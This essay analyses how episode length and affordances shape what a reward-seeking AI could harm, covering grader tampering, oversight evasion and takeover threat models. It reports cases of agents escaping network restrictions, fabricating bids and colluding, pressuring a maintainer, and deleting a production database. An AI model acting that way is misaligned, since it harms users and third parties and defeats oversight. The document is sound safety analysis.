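Episode length matters mainly through its effect on p. Suppose a model can spend its whole episode looking for a way into its grader, with a 1% chance of finding one in each hour. Its chance of success is about 8% in an eight-hour episode, 52% in three days and 82% in a week. With c = 1, the attempt becomes worthwhile at 161 hours (a little under seven days) if r = 0.6, and at 69 hours if r = 0.

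These figures assume that the chance is the same every hour and that nobody notices the search. In a real takeover, p might instead stay at zero for months and then rise quickly. Carlsmith's six-month case is of this kind. On a shorter episode, an attempt there would gain the model nothing, and would leave it worse off unless c is 0 and it has nothing to lose.

An impossible task sets r to 0, because honest work earns nothing. If failed subversion also has no penalty, any chance of success makes subversion worthwhile. In the leap-year repair, a caught cheat and an honest failure both score 0, so c = 0. A model that expects to fix the bug honestly in three attempts out of eight gets more expected reward by cheating if it thinks cheating works more than 37.5% of the time. If it cannot fix the bug at all, it gains by cheating whenever cheating has any chance of working.

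The value of r can also fall during an episode. A model may start a three-day project expecting 0.6 from honest work and discover on the second day that its approach cannot succeed. With c = 1, the chance of success it needs in order to misbehave drops from 0.8 to 0.5, although its goals and abilities have not changed. Redwood Research expects some of the most blatant misbehaviour to come from reward seekers trying to rescue a failing run. Mallen observes that current models seem particularly prone to misbehave on very ambitious or impossible tasks, perhaps because they cannot succeed without cheating or lying.

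A short episode has a less welcome effect on c. A reward seeker cares only about punishments that lower this episode's score, so it has no reason to fear retraining or shutdown after the score is final. Mallen expects reward seekers to be easy to notice at first, partly because they may not care whether anyone catches them later and the current episode is their only chance to get what they want.

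Developers could raise c by checking the work for longer before they give the score. For example, auditors could take a week to look for cheating and subtract a point when they find it. But that week then becomes part of the episode, in Carlsmith's sense, and a model that can still influence events during it has a reason to interfere with the audit, so the longer check may raise p as well.

### Modest goals

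A reward seeker's goal is modest as well as short-lived. Carlsmith contrasts a model told to maximise the number of paperclips across all time and space with one told to make between three and five paperclips before 5 pm today. The second model can achieve more than 99% of its goal without a destructive grab for power. A reward seeker whose score cannot exceed 1 is in a similar position if it can do its task. Honest work already earns it nearly the maximum score, so r is close to 1 and subversion is worth attempting only if it is nearly certain to succeed.

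This also helps developers because giving a high score takes almost no resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips in proportion to their number and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To stop it rebelling, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources, and it might not believe them. The arithmetic is the same for a reward seeker with p = 0.5 and c = 0, which tampers with the grader unless honest work earns more than 0.5. But a developer can give it 0.9 by writing a number in a database. Redwood Research proposes a similar approach, in which developers credibly give such models most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. Mallen admits that this may make the models less useful and would not work at every level of ability.

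Modest goals do not always lead to modest behaviour. Carlsmith mentions a model that wants to solve one maths problem correctly and uses enormous amounts of computing power to check its answer again and again, because each check makes it slightly more certain. If the paperclip maker discovered at 4 pm that there was no wire in the building, it could reach its target only by stealing some.

Mallen's main worry about very capable reward seekers is similar. A model may expect people to give it a high score and still consider them unreliable, especially while AI is changing the balance of power around them. If honest work earns a reward of 0.99, successful subversion earns 1 and failed subversion earns −1, then subversion has the higher expected reward once its chance of success exceeds 99.5%. A model that could defeat any human response might reach that figure, and taking the reward by force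 would then be safer. Mallen is somewhat sceptical that such an unambitious goal would directly motivate a takeover of the entire world. He also doubts that systems this capable would still be reward seekers, because he expects different training methods and pressure towards more ambitious motives by then.

Modest goals therefore offer less protection when the model cannot do its task or is almost sure to win a conflict. The first case has little to do with episode length, since even a ten-minute task can be impossible.

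### Will training episodes stay short?

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, finds the likely length of training tasks reassuring. Speaking for himself in an interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed that companies could easily train deceptive models by accident. But he did not expect them to do reinforcement learning on tasks that last a year, and suggested "a week or a month at most". He predicted that such training would teach a model to cheat when cheating brings reward within that time. He thought a model would need much longer-term goals to want to take over the world.

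Shah's argument concerns the goals a model will learn, whereas Carlsmith's six-month case concerns what a model with a short-term goal will do. Shah has to assume that training on short tasks produces short-term goals, though he does not claim that it must. He accepts that a model which learns to deceive on short tasks might go on to deceive on long ones, and says he knows of no argument ruling this out, but he doesn't think people should expect it by default.

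In his written introduction, Wiblin, who conducted the interview, gives a lower figure than Shah did. He writes that companies are running reinforcement learning "over a week at most" for now. One reader compared this with OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, a month after the interview came out. It describes a model that may act without supervision for hours, days or even weeks. The reader wondered whether OpenAI was already training on runs longer than a week, and whether that would change Shah's prediction.

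The two statements are compatible. OpenAI describes how long the model may work when people use it, but does not give the length of its training episodes. It says it trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs, which suggests that some of the training runs were long too. Shah's upper figure of a month would also allow for training episodes that last weeks. He was speaking on 4 December 2025, some months before OpenAI reported its experience with the model.

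A reward seeker acts on how long it believes its episode is. If it believes a three-week project is one episode, it has three weeks for a harmful plan to increase its reward, whatever the limit on episode length in training.

A one-week limit also wouldn't rule out the kind of behaviour that OpenAI has already seen. Its model had instructions to post results only on the company's internal chat, but the public coding project it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in the restrictions that kept it off the public internet, then submitted its work on GitHub.

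## Four ways to measure the length of a task

OpenAI's model searched for an hour before it found a hole in its restrictions, Shah expects training tasks to last a month at most, and the takeover that Carlsmith imagines takes at least six months. These are all clock times. The best-known measure of AI progress is also in hours, but it counts the hours a skilled person would need for a task. A model that can do 16-hour tasks by this measure doesn't necessarily work for 16 hours, and its developer didn't necessarily train it on 16-hour episodes.

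Human time is how long a skilled person would take to do a task, wall-clock time is how long the agent takes, and the number of actions or tokens is how much the agent does. The fourth measure, episode length, is the span whose consequences training rewards or punishes.

### One task, measured four ways

Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes a programming task from METR's tests. The code has to process payments from different time zones and in different currencies, and recognise when two records describe the same payment. Human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

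METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't give the agents' own times, because they vary a great deal with the set-up, but it reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Agents often write code in one go and need to look up less. Suppose an agent does the payment task five times faster than the experts, takes one action every 30 seconds, and uses 2,000 tokens per action.

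| Length | Payment task | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 23 h 37 min | Average of human experts |
| Wall-clock time | 4 h 43 min | Assumes five times human speed |
| Actions and tokens | About 570 actions, 1.1 million tokens | Assumes 30 seconds and 2,000 tokens per action |
| Episode | 4 h 43 min, or 30 days | Depends on when the developer gives the reward |

When METR runs the task as a test, there is no episode, because METR does not update the model afterward. If a developer trained a model on a similar task and ran hidden checks on the finished code, the episode would last as long as the run. If the developer instead installed the code and counted duplicate charges for 30 days before giving the reward, the episode would last more than 30 days, even though the agent stopped working on the first afternoon.

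A reward seeker would use the length of the episode to judge whether a plan can earn reward in time. The number of actions it can take limits how much of the plan it can carry out. The time a human would need is a rough guide to whether the plan is too difficult for it.

### How METR builds its time horizon

METR uses software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It runs the model six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.

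The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. METR uses a logistic curve on the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{k}}$$

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and k is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals H, whatever k is. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, METR estimates that H is at least 16 hours, and Naam puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If H were exactly 16 hours, k would be 1, and the model would have a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task and about 40% on the payment task.

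These percentages combine two kinds of uncertainty. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest.

METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split the problems between them. Debugging a complex system counts as one long task, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

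The choice of tasks limits what the measure can show about harmful plans. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's tasks involve no other agents and rarely limit resources or punish mistakes. A plan to take over a company's computers would face all three difficulties, so a 16-hour horizon probably overstates how long such a plan could be and still succeed. But searching for a hole in a security barrier is closer to METR's tasks, because the agent can tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

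### From four minutes to sixteen hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for the models up to February 2026. The last row comes from METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added by METR in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

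METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. After enlarging its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its figures.

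The most recent models have a large effect on these estimates. An increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months means a doubling every 4.7 months. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time is 5.6 months at the lower end and 3.5 months at the upper end.

That uncertainty is why METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the model usually fails. METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228 in total. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest of them. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that for its longest tasks METR more often has only rough guesses of how long people take. She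 still thinks progress has been faster than she expected. In January 2026 her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly half of that within weeks.

An hour of human time also does not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the easier range.

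In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where a task needs judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

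Records of real work suggest a shorter horizon than the benchmark does. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. A 50% horizon for this work would therefore be closer to two or three hours than to 16. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

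These hours differ somewhat from METR's, because METR's professionals come to a task with little background, like a new hire. Naam notes that an expert in the field might need as little as a tenth of the time. A 16-hour METR task could then take someone inside the company two hours. That would explain part of the gap, and the messiness of real work probably explains much of the rest.

### How long agents run

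Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2025 Anthropic claimed its AI could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat app. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, has described letting GPT-5 think for two days about a problem he and his students had failed to solve for years. The longest runs, which may last weeks, are those of the internal OpenAI model that later submitted its work on GitHub. OpenAI designed it to work for very long periods and used it to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane.

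These are companies' accounts of their own systems, and they seldom include the resources the agent used. OpenAI does publish the value of its researchers' daily agent use at list prices. In October 2026 the median was $2,400 per researcher and the 90th percentile was $23,000. But those sums cover all the agents a researcher uses, so you can't work out from them what a single long run costs.

Total running time can also mislead, because it doesn't show how many agents shared the work. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, explains that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 "agent-workdays" converts total running time into eight-hour days. That comes to about 25 hours, which could be one agent working for 25 hours or 25 agents working for an hour each.

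A long run can also be easy. An agent that monitors another model's training may run for days and do little except read a graph every few minutes. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A reward seeker that watches a graph for three days has three days in which a harmful plan could earn it more reward, even though the work would take a person very little effort.

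### How long training episodes are

Companies say much less about the length of their training episodes. Shah's upper limit of a month and Wiblin's of a week are informal estimates, and OpenAI gives no figure for its long-running model.

Published research gives lengths in tokens. In the CompactionRL experiments, where the agent summarised its own history, runs reached about 320,000 tokens. At the rates assumed for the payment task, that is 160 actions and 80 minutes of clock time. The payment task would need more than three times as many tokens.

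Comparing training time with human time can easily exaggerate how much shorter episodes are than tasks, because an agent may work faster than a person. At five times human speed, an agent finishes 16 hours of human work in a little over three hours, and a month of full-time human work (about 160 hours) in 32 hours. A company could therefore train on month-long programming projects without any episode lasting more than two days. Long episodes are much harder to avoid when the agent has to wait for customers, laboratory experiments or a year's accounts.

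### Why long episodes are hard to train on

One reason is that long episodes produce few rewards. Suppose a company keeps 1,000 agents working at once, and each agent gets one reward at the end of its episode.

| Episode length | Rewards per day | Successive rounds in six months | Time to collect 40,000 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 144,000 | About 26,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 182 | 40 days |
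| 30 days | 33 | 6 | More than 3 years |

More computers would let the company run more agents but not more rounds. With 30-day episodes, a model can use what it learns from its first round in only five more. The company could start new agents every day instead of waiting for a round to finish, but each reward would still be for the behaviour of a model 30 days out of date.

The other reason is that a single score at the end gives little information about which actions mattered. Suppose one action, such as writing a test before changing the code, raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. Outcomes vary so much by chance that it takes about 20,000 attempts with the action and 20,000 without it to see the difference clearly (at two standard errors), which gives the 40,000 rewards in the last column. Training doesn't examine actions one at a time, and it can pool evidence from similar actions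 in different tasks, so it needs fewer attempts than this, but pooling doesn't shorten a 30-day episode.

Long tasks can also produce no information. If each action has a 1% chance of ruining the work beyond repair, an agent succeeds on 37% of tasks that take 100 actions, but on only about 0.3% of tasks that take 570, like the payment task. Eight attempts at the longer task would all fail about 97% of the time. When they did, every reward would equal the average of 0, so the rule in the leap-year example would leave the model unchanged. Real agents do better because they can notice and repair many of their mistakes.

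Developers can reward intermediate steps to get more frequent and more specific feedback, but somebody then has to judge which steps are good. This can be easy for code, since a program can run the tests after every change. According to Newsroom America's summary, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

### Rewarding the expected result

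Long-term tasks don't require long episodes. Carlsmith suggests that a developer could build an agent out of trained components without training the whole agent on long-term results. Or the developer could reward each decision for the results that supervisors expect from it, as the profit-seeking company does in his earlier example.

In the payment task, a reviewer might read the finished code, look at the first day of real payments, and estimate how many duplicate charges the code will allow over the next year. The reviewer can give the reward within two days. Under a strict form of process-based feedback, developers would never look at results. Carlsmith's version lets them look at whatever results they can get in reasonable time and estimate the rest.

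A model could score well under this arrangement by aiming at the reviewer's verdict, in which case it is a reward seeker and its episode ends when the verdict arrives. It could also score well by caring about the payment system working for the whole year, which is what the company wants. Carlsmith leaves open which kind of model training would produce. He compares the model to an employee whose boss is very good at judging whether today's work will make money later. An employee who tries to make money can do just as well as one who studies the boss, and doesn't have to spend time thinking about the boss.

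If the company gets the second kind of model, the model's goal extends beyond its episode. No update depended on what actually happened in the eleventh month, but the reviewer's estimates covered that month, so training on them taught the model to plan that far ahead. Carlsmith argues that in this kind of training, how far ahead a model learns to plan depends mainly on the period the evaluations cover and isn't limited by the length of the episode.

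Because such estimates are imprecise, the company also can't be sure which long-term goal it has produced. For example, it may have wanted a model that pursues profit only by honest means, and may be relying on that honesty to keep the model from scheming. But the reviewer might give the same high marks to a model that would lie when lying was more profitable, because its work so far looks equally promising.

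Carlsmith suggests that if the supervisors judge well, a model with such a goal might gain little by faking good behaviour to protect it, since honestly pursuing the goal already earns nearly the highest reward. He still considers these models at risk of becoming schemers, partly because their training, like training on month-long episodes, gets them used to thinking about the distant future.

A company that succeeds in making a model care about the result of its work can therefore lose the limit that short episodes place on harm. A reward seeker stops caring about the payment system once the reviewer has scored it, but a model that really wants the system to run for a year without duplicate charges has a reason to object if the company decides to replace it in the third month.

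## What an agent can reach within an episode

One view is that the harm an agent could do depends much more on its affordances than on the length of its episode. Affordances are what an agent is in a position to use, such as its tools, credentials, money, network access and contacts. An agent that has the password to a hospital's patient records for one minute could do far more damage than an agent that plays chess for a month.

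*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report for policymakers, concentrates on affordances because developers can act on them without first settling which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. Researchers do not agree on either question. The report recommends giving a system only the affordances its task requires, after working through every action that each new one would make possible.

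Carlsmith says that one way to stop a reward-seeking model from seizing control of its reward process is to deny it the opportunity. This works only while monitoring and security are strong enough for that model, and they have to stay strong enough as models improve.

### Reachable outcomes

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024) separates what a system could do with any affordances from what it can do with the ones it has now. For example, a chatbot in cold storage cannot hold a conversation until somebody loads it onto a computer. The paper also defines "reachable" capabilities as what a system can do now plus what it could do with affordances it can get for itself. Its example is GPT-4, which may fail to add two six-digit numbers but could browse the web, find a calculator and get the right answer.

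This definition has no deadline, but a reward seeker must act before its episode ends. An outcome is reachable within an episode if some sequence of permitted or obtainable actions can bring it about, or set it irreversibly in motion, before the episode ends, even if the damage appears later. Permitted actions are narrower than affordances. An email account is an affordance, for example, but the agent may be permitted to send only messages that a person has approved. Obtainable actions are those the agent has no access to at the start but could gain access to, for example by finding a password in a file.

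Checking an agent's tools one at a time can miss outcomes that the tools make possible together. An agent that can only read files cannot delete a database, and neither can one that can only send requests over the internet. An agent with both abilities can delete a database if a file contains the right password. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proposes computing everything that a set of tools makes possible in combination, and recomputing it whenever somebody adds or removes a tool. A developer could then check a new combination with one lookup. But the calculation needs a correct description of what the agent can access, and it's possible that nobody knows the password is in the file.

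Many reachable harms are of no use to a reward seeker. A harm is relevant if the best plan that causes it has a higher expected reward than the best plan that avoids it:

$$\max_{\tau\ \text{causes}\ h}\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \;>\; \max_{\tau\ \text{avoids}\ h}\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$$

Here τ is a sequence of actions, h is the harm, and R is the reward on the episode.

Suppose an agent has an hour to copy a customer database to a new server, but the disk is full. The grader checks only that the copy loads. If the agent asks for more disk space, it won't get an answer until tomorrow, and its reward will be 0. If it deletes the old backups, it can finish the copy and get a reward of 1. A reward-seeking agent therefore has a reason to delete the backups. It would lose that reason if the grader also checked that the backups still exist, and it couldn't delete them if it didn't have permission.

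If the two sides of the inequality are equal, a pure reward seeker has no reason to cause the harm or to take care to avoid it. An agent can cause any reachable harm by accident, whatever its incentives.

### Four agents

An agent might review requests to delete old patient records. It answers "approve" or "refuse", receives its reward, and stops. Its episode lasts one action, but a wrong approval destroys records that nobody can replace. If the grader rewards it for clearing the queue, it will approve everything.

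Redwood Research's argument that a takeover is hard to carry out in a few actions applies to an agent that has to build up its own power. An agent doesn't have to do that if somebody has already connected its answer to an irreversible action. Stix and colleagues would rule out some of these connections, including direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. They also point out that the setting alone does not determine the danger. A system that transcribes archived military documents and one that helps select targets both work for the military, but only a targeting mistake could kill people within minutes.

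At the other extreme, an agent might play chess for a year and be able to do nothing except move pieces. It can reach only positions on the board. More time may make it a better player but won't let it reach anything else. This holds only if moving pieces really is all it can do. If it sends its moves by typing commands into a computer that also stores the results, for example, it may be able to edit the results.

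An agent that has production credentials (passwords for the live system that customers use) for an hour can delete, alter or copy customers' data and take the service offline. A week would give it more chances to do these things, but it could do each of them with a few commands in the first minute.

The outcomes an agent can reach are hardest to list when it has a week, some money, an email account and internet access. It can rent computers, hire people, open accounts and try to persuade anyone who reads its messages. Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, gives some idea of what such an agent might do. In it, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the headline score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs.

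In results that Andon Labs released in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model made up supplier bids during the test. It was competing with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and the models could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

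The models needed only email and control over their own prices to do this. If lying to suppliers raises the final balance, any model that wants a high score has a reason to harm them this way. The results don't show that these models wanted the score for its own sake, and a model may behave differently with real suppliers.

In a case outside a simulation, an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision (Anthropic, 2026). To do this, it needed only somewhere to publish. An agent that earns reward when a maintainer accepts its code would have a motive for such an attack, although nobody has shown that this agent was a reward seeker.

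### A database deleted in nine seconds

A real accident closely resembles the case of the hour-long agent with production credentials. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which relies on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

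Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the user's Railway account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within it, such as the copy of a system that programmers use for testing. The agent sent a deletion request to an old part of Railway's system that carried out deletions immediately. Anyone who deleted the same data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

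Crane said that the request had also deleted the backups. Abdelwahab writes that it had only made them look unavailable, and that Railway had separate copies elsewhere and recovered all the data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model, citing the token's broad permissions and a system that let one request delete a database without confirmation.

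The available accounts describe an error. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and in Abdelwahab's account it judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. There is no sign that it expected a better score for deleting the data. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post for the database company Prisma, mentions other accidents. In one, an agent wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. In another, an agent responded to a warning by deleting 87 tables. Madden blames the tools more than the agents, though Prisma has a commercial interest in that view.

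The PocketOS case is evidence about what an agent can reach in a short time, but it is little evidence about what agents want. A reward seeker with the same token could have sent the same request in the same nine seconds if deleting the data had raised its score. Almost any episode long enough for useful work lasts longer than nine seconds. Smaller tasks would have shortened the agent's episodes, but the token would still have been on the disk.

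Railway has since changed its system so that every deletion takes 48 hours to become final. An agent can still send the same request just as quickly, but the owner can now undo the deletion within that time.

### Consequences that outlast the episode

The consequences of a reward seeker's actions can outlast the episode, even though it only wants reward within the episode. Carlsmith's short-episode reward seeker might open a security hole this afternoon to get the answers to its tests, though it would not plant one to use next year. It would have no reason to close the hole afterwards, because doing so would take extra actions and earn no reward. An attacker could then use the hole next year, whether or not the model meant to help him.

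The attack on the matplotlib maintainer could also stay online long after the agent's task ended. Stix and colleagues give a much more serious example, in which an AI system escalates a military conflict and sets off mutual bombing. Turning off the system would not stop the bombing, because by then the armies would be fighting each other.

Their report rates failures of control on two scales. Severity is how many people a failure affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. "Deviation" covers failures that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" covers severe harm that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, as with the bombing. "Strict loss of control" covers maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction. Neither scale measures how long the system itself was running.

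An undo period can help even if it doesn't change the agent's behavior. Suppose a reward seeker has an hour to clean up customer records, damages some of them, and deletes the damaged ones before the grader looks. With a 48-hour undo period, the agent still has a reason to delete them, because the grader won't see them. But when the owner notices the next day that records are missing, they can restore the deleted records and compare them with the originals.

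### Ranking harms by what they require

The table orders six harms roughly by how much an agent needs in order to cause them.

| Harm | What the agent needs | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating a test | Permission to edit the test, or a view of the stored answers | Access |
| Damaging a user's data | A credential that can change or delete the data | Access |
| Breaching a third party | Network access, and a security flaw or someone else's password | Access, then time to search |
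| Acquiring resources | An account that can hold money or rent computers, and people to trade with | Both |
| Disabling oversight | Control over logs, monitors or the people who review its work | Both |
| Takeover | Control over many systems and people, against resistance | Time, number of actions and ability |

The order does not measure severity. An agent may need only one credential to delete a hospital's records, which could lead to deaths, while acquiring a few hundred dollars does little harm.

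Time matters least for cheating on tests and deleting data. A model that can edit its tests can cheat in seconds, and the PocketOS deletion was almost as quick. A breach takes longer if the agent has to look for a way in. OpenAI's model, for example, spent an hour finding a hole in its restrictions. Acquiring money usually takes longer still, because customers have to buy things and payments have to arrive. An agent that already has a company's bank details can skip much of this.

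Disabling oversight for a long time is harder than disabling it briefly. An agent that controls a log can delete an entry immediately, but to keep people from noticing anything for a month, it has to keep dealing with new reports, new staff and routine checks. A reward seeker needs to hide its behaviour only until its score is final, so a short episode makes hiding easier. This is an exception to the general pattern, in which more time helps the agent.

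The reward also affects which of these harms a reward seeker would attempt. Cheating on a test raises the agent's score directly, while damaging data usually helps only if it hides a failure or removes an obstacle. Money is useful if the score counts money, as in Vending-Bench, or if the agent can spend it on the task. Disabling oversight is useful if the overseer would otherwise lower the score. A takeover would give the agent control over its score, but for most tasks there are much easier ways to get a high one.

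### Power and the discount factor

Affordances and time both enter a formal measure of power by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Turner is the researcher who argued that reward need not become a model's goal. In this paper, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The measure is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

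Here s is the agent's situation and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. R is a goal drawn at random from a collection 𝒟, and it assigns a reward to every situation. V* is the largest discounted total reward that an agent with that goal could collect, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s. The fraction in front turns the total into a kind of average per step, so that the measure does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

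A small example shows what γ does. Suppose every situation has a random reward between 0 and 1. From position A, an agent can move to any of three situations and stay there. From position B, it has to spend one step in a waiting room, after which it can choose from ten situations and stay. The best of three random numbers averages 0.75, the best of ten averages 0.91, and the waiting room averages 0.5. The formula gives A a power of 0.75 whatever γ is, and gives B

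$$0.5\,(1-\gamma)+0.91\,\gamma$$

B has more power than A only if γ is above about 0.61. With a fixed deadline and no discounting, A is better on average for an agent with two steps left, and B for an agent with three.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that this pattern may be general. Optimal agents may tend to gather power they can use soon if their discount factor is low, and power that becomes useful later if it is near 1. A short horizon would then change which kind of power an agent seeks. For example, the agent would take a password already within reach instead of spending weeks winning an administrator's trust.

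Turner and colleagues also prove that if one action leaves an agent with a copy of every option that another action offers, plus more, then under certain conditions it is the better action for most goals. The strict version of this result holds for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, an agent cares only about its next state, so if rewards are random and independent, having more options later gives it no reason to prefer one action over another.

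"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives a result about shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Shutdown leads to one situation that the agent can never leave, while staying on usually gives access to many others, so for most goals a perfect agent avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, the player usually does better on average by staying alive, even if an arbitrary scoring system replaces the usual one. The paper only conjectures that agents with a discount factor γ close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

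A reward seeker on an afternoon's task does not fit these assumptions well. Its one goal is a high score, and that goal isn't drawn at random. "Most goals" in the proofs means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among situations, and developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. The proofs also assume that the agent can see its whole situation and always acts perfectly, which is not true of real models. Even in the paper's setting, an agent does not always do best by seeking power. In one example, the action that leads to more power (0.75 against 0.67) is the better choice for only a third of random goals.

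The measure still helps compare the roles of time and affordances. A longer horizon gives an agent a reason to take a slow route to many other situations if it has one, but changing γ does not create new routes.

### Time as a way to gain access

An agent with more time can acquire affordances it did not start with, which is the strongest objection to the view that only affordances matter. It can search for passwords, look for flaws in software, or ask people for access. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access.

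Suppose an agent needs three credentials to reach a company's payroll system, and each one opens the place where it can look for the next. In each hour of searching, it has a 5% chance of finding the next credential, and it can find at most one an hour. If k credentials are missing and the episode lasts T hours, its chance of finding them all is

$$P = 1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{T}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\;0.95^{\,T-j}$$

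| Credentials missing at the start | 1 hour | 8 hours | 3 days | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 5% | 34% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Two | 0% | 6% | 88% | Over 99% |
| Three | 0% | 0.6% | 70% | 99% |

An agent that starts with every credential it needs can reach payroll in an episode of any length, as with the PocketOS token. Lengthening the episode from eight hours to three days nearly triples the agent's chance of reaching payroll if one credential is missing, and multiplies it by more than a hundred if three are missing. Episode length therefore matters most for harms that take a long chain of steps, and a takeover would probably take far more than three.

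Access can also substitute for time. An agent that starts with one of the three credentials has about the same chance of having all three after 8 hours as an agent that starts with none has after 18 hours. In this example, a developer who leaves one password exposed has given the agent the equivalent of ten more hours. The chess agent has a 0% chance of finding anything in any hour, so even a year of searching would not help it.

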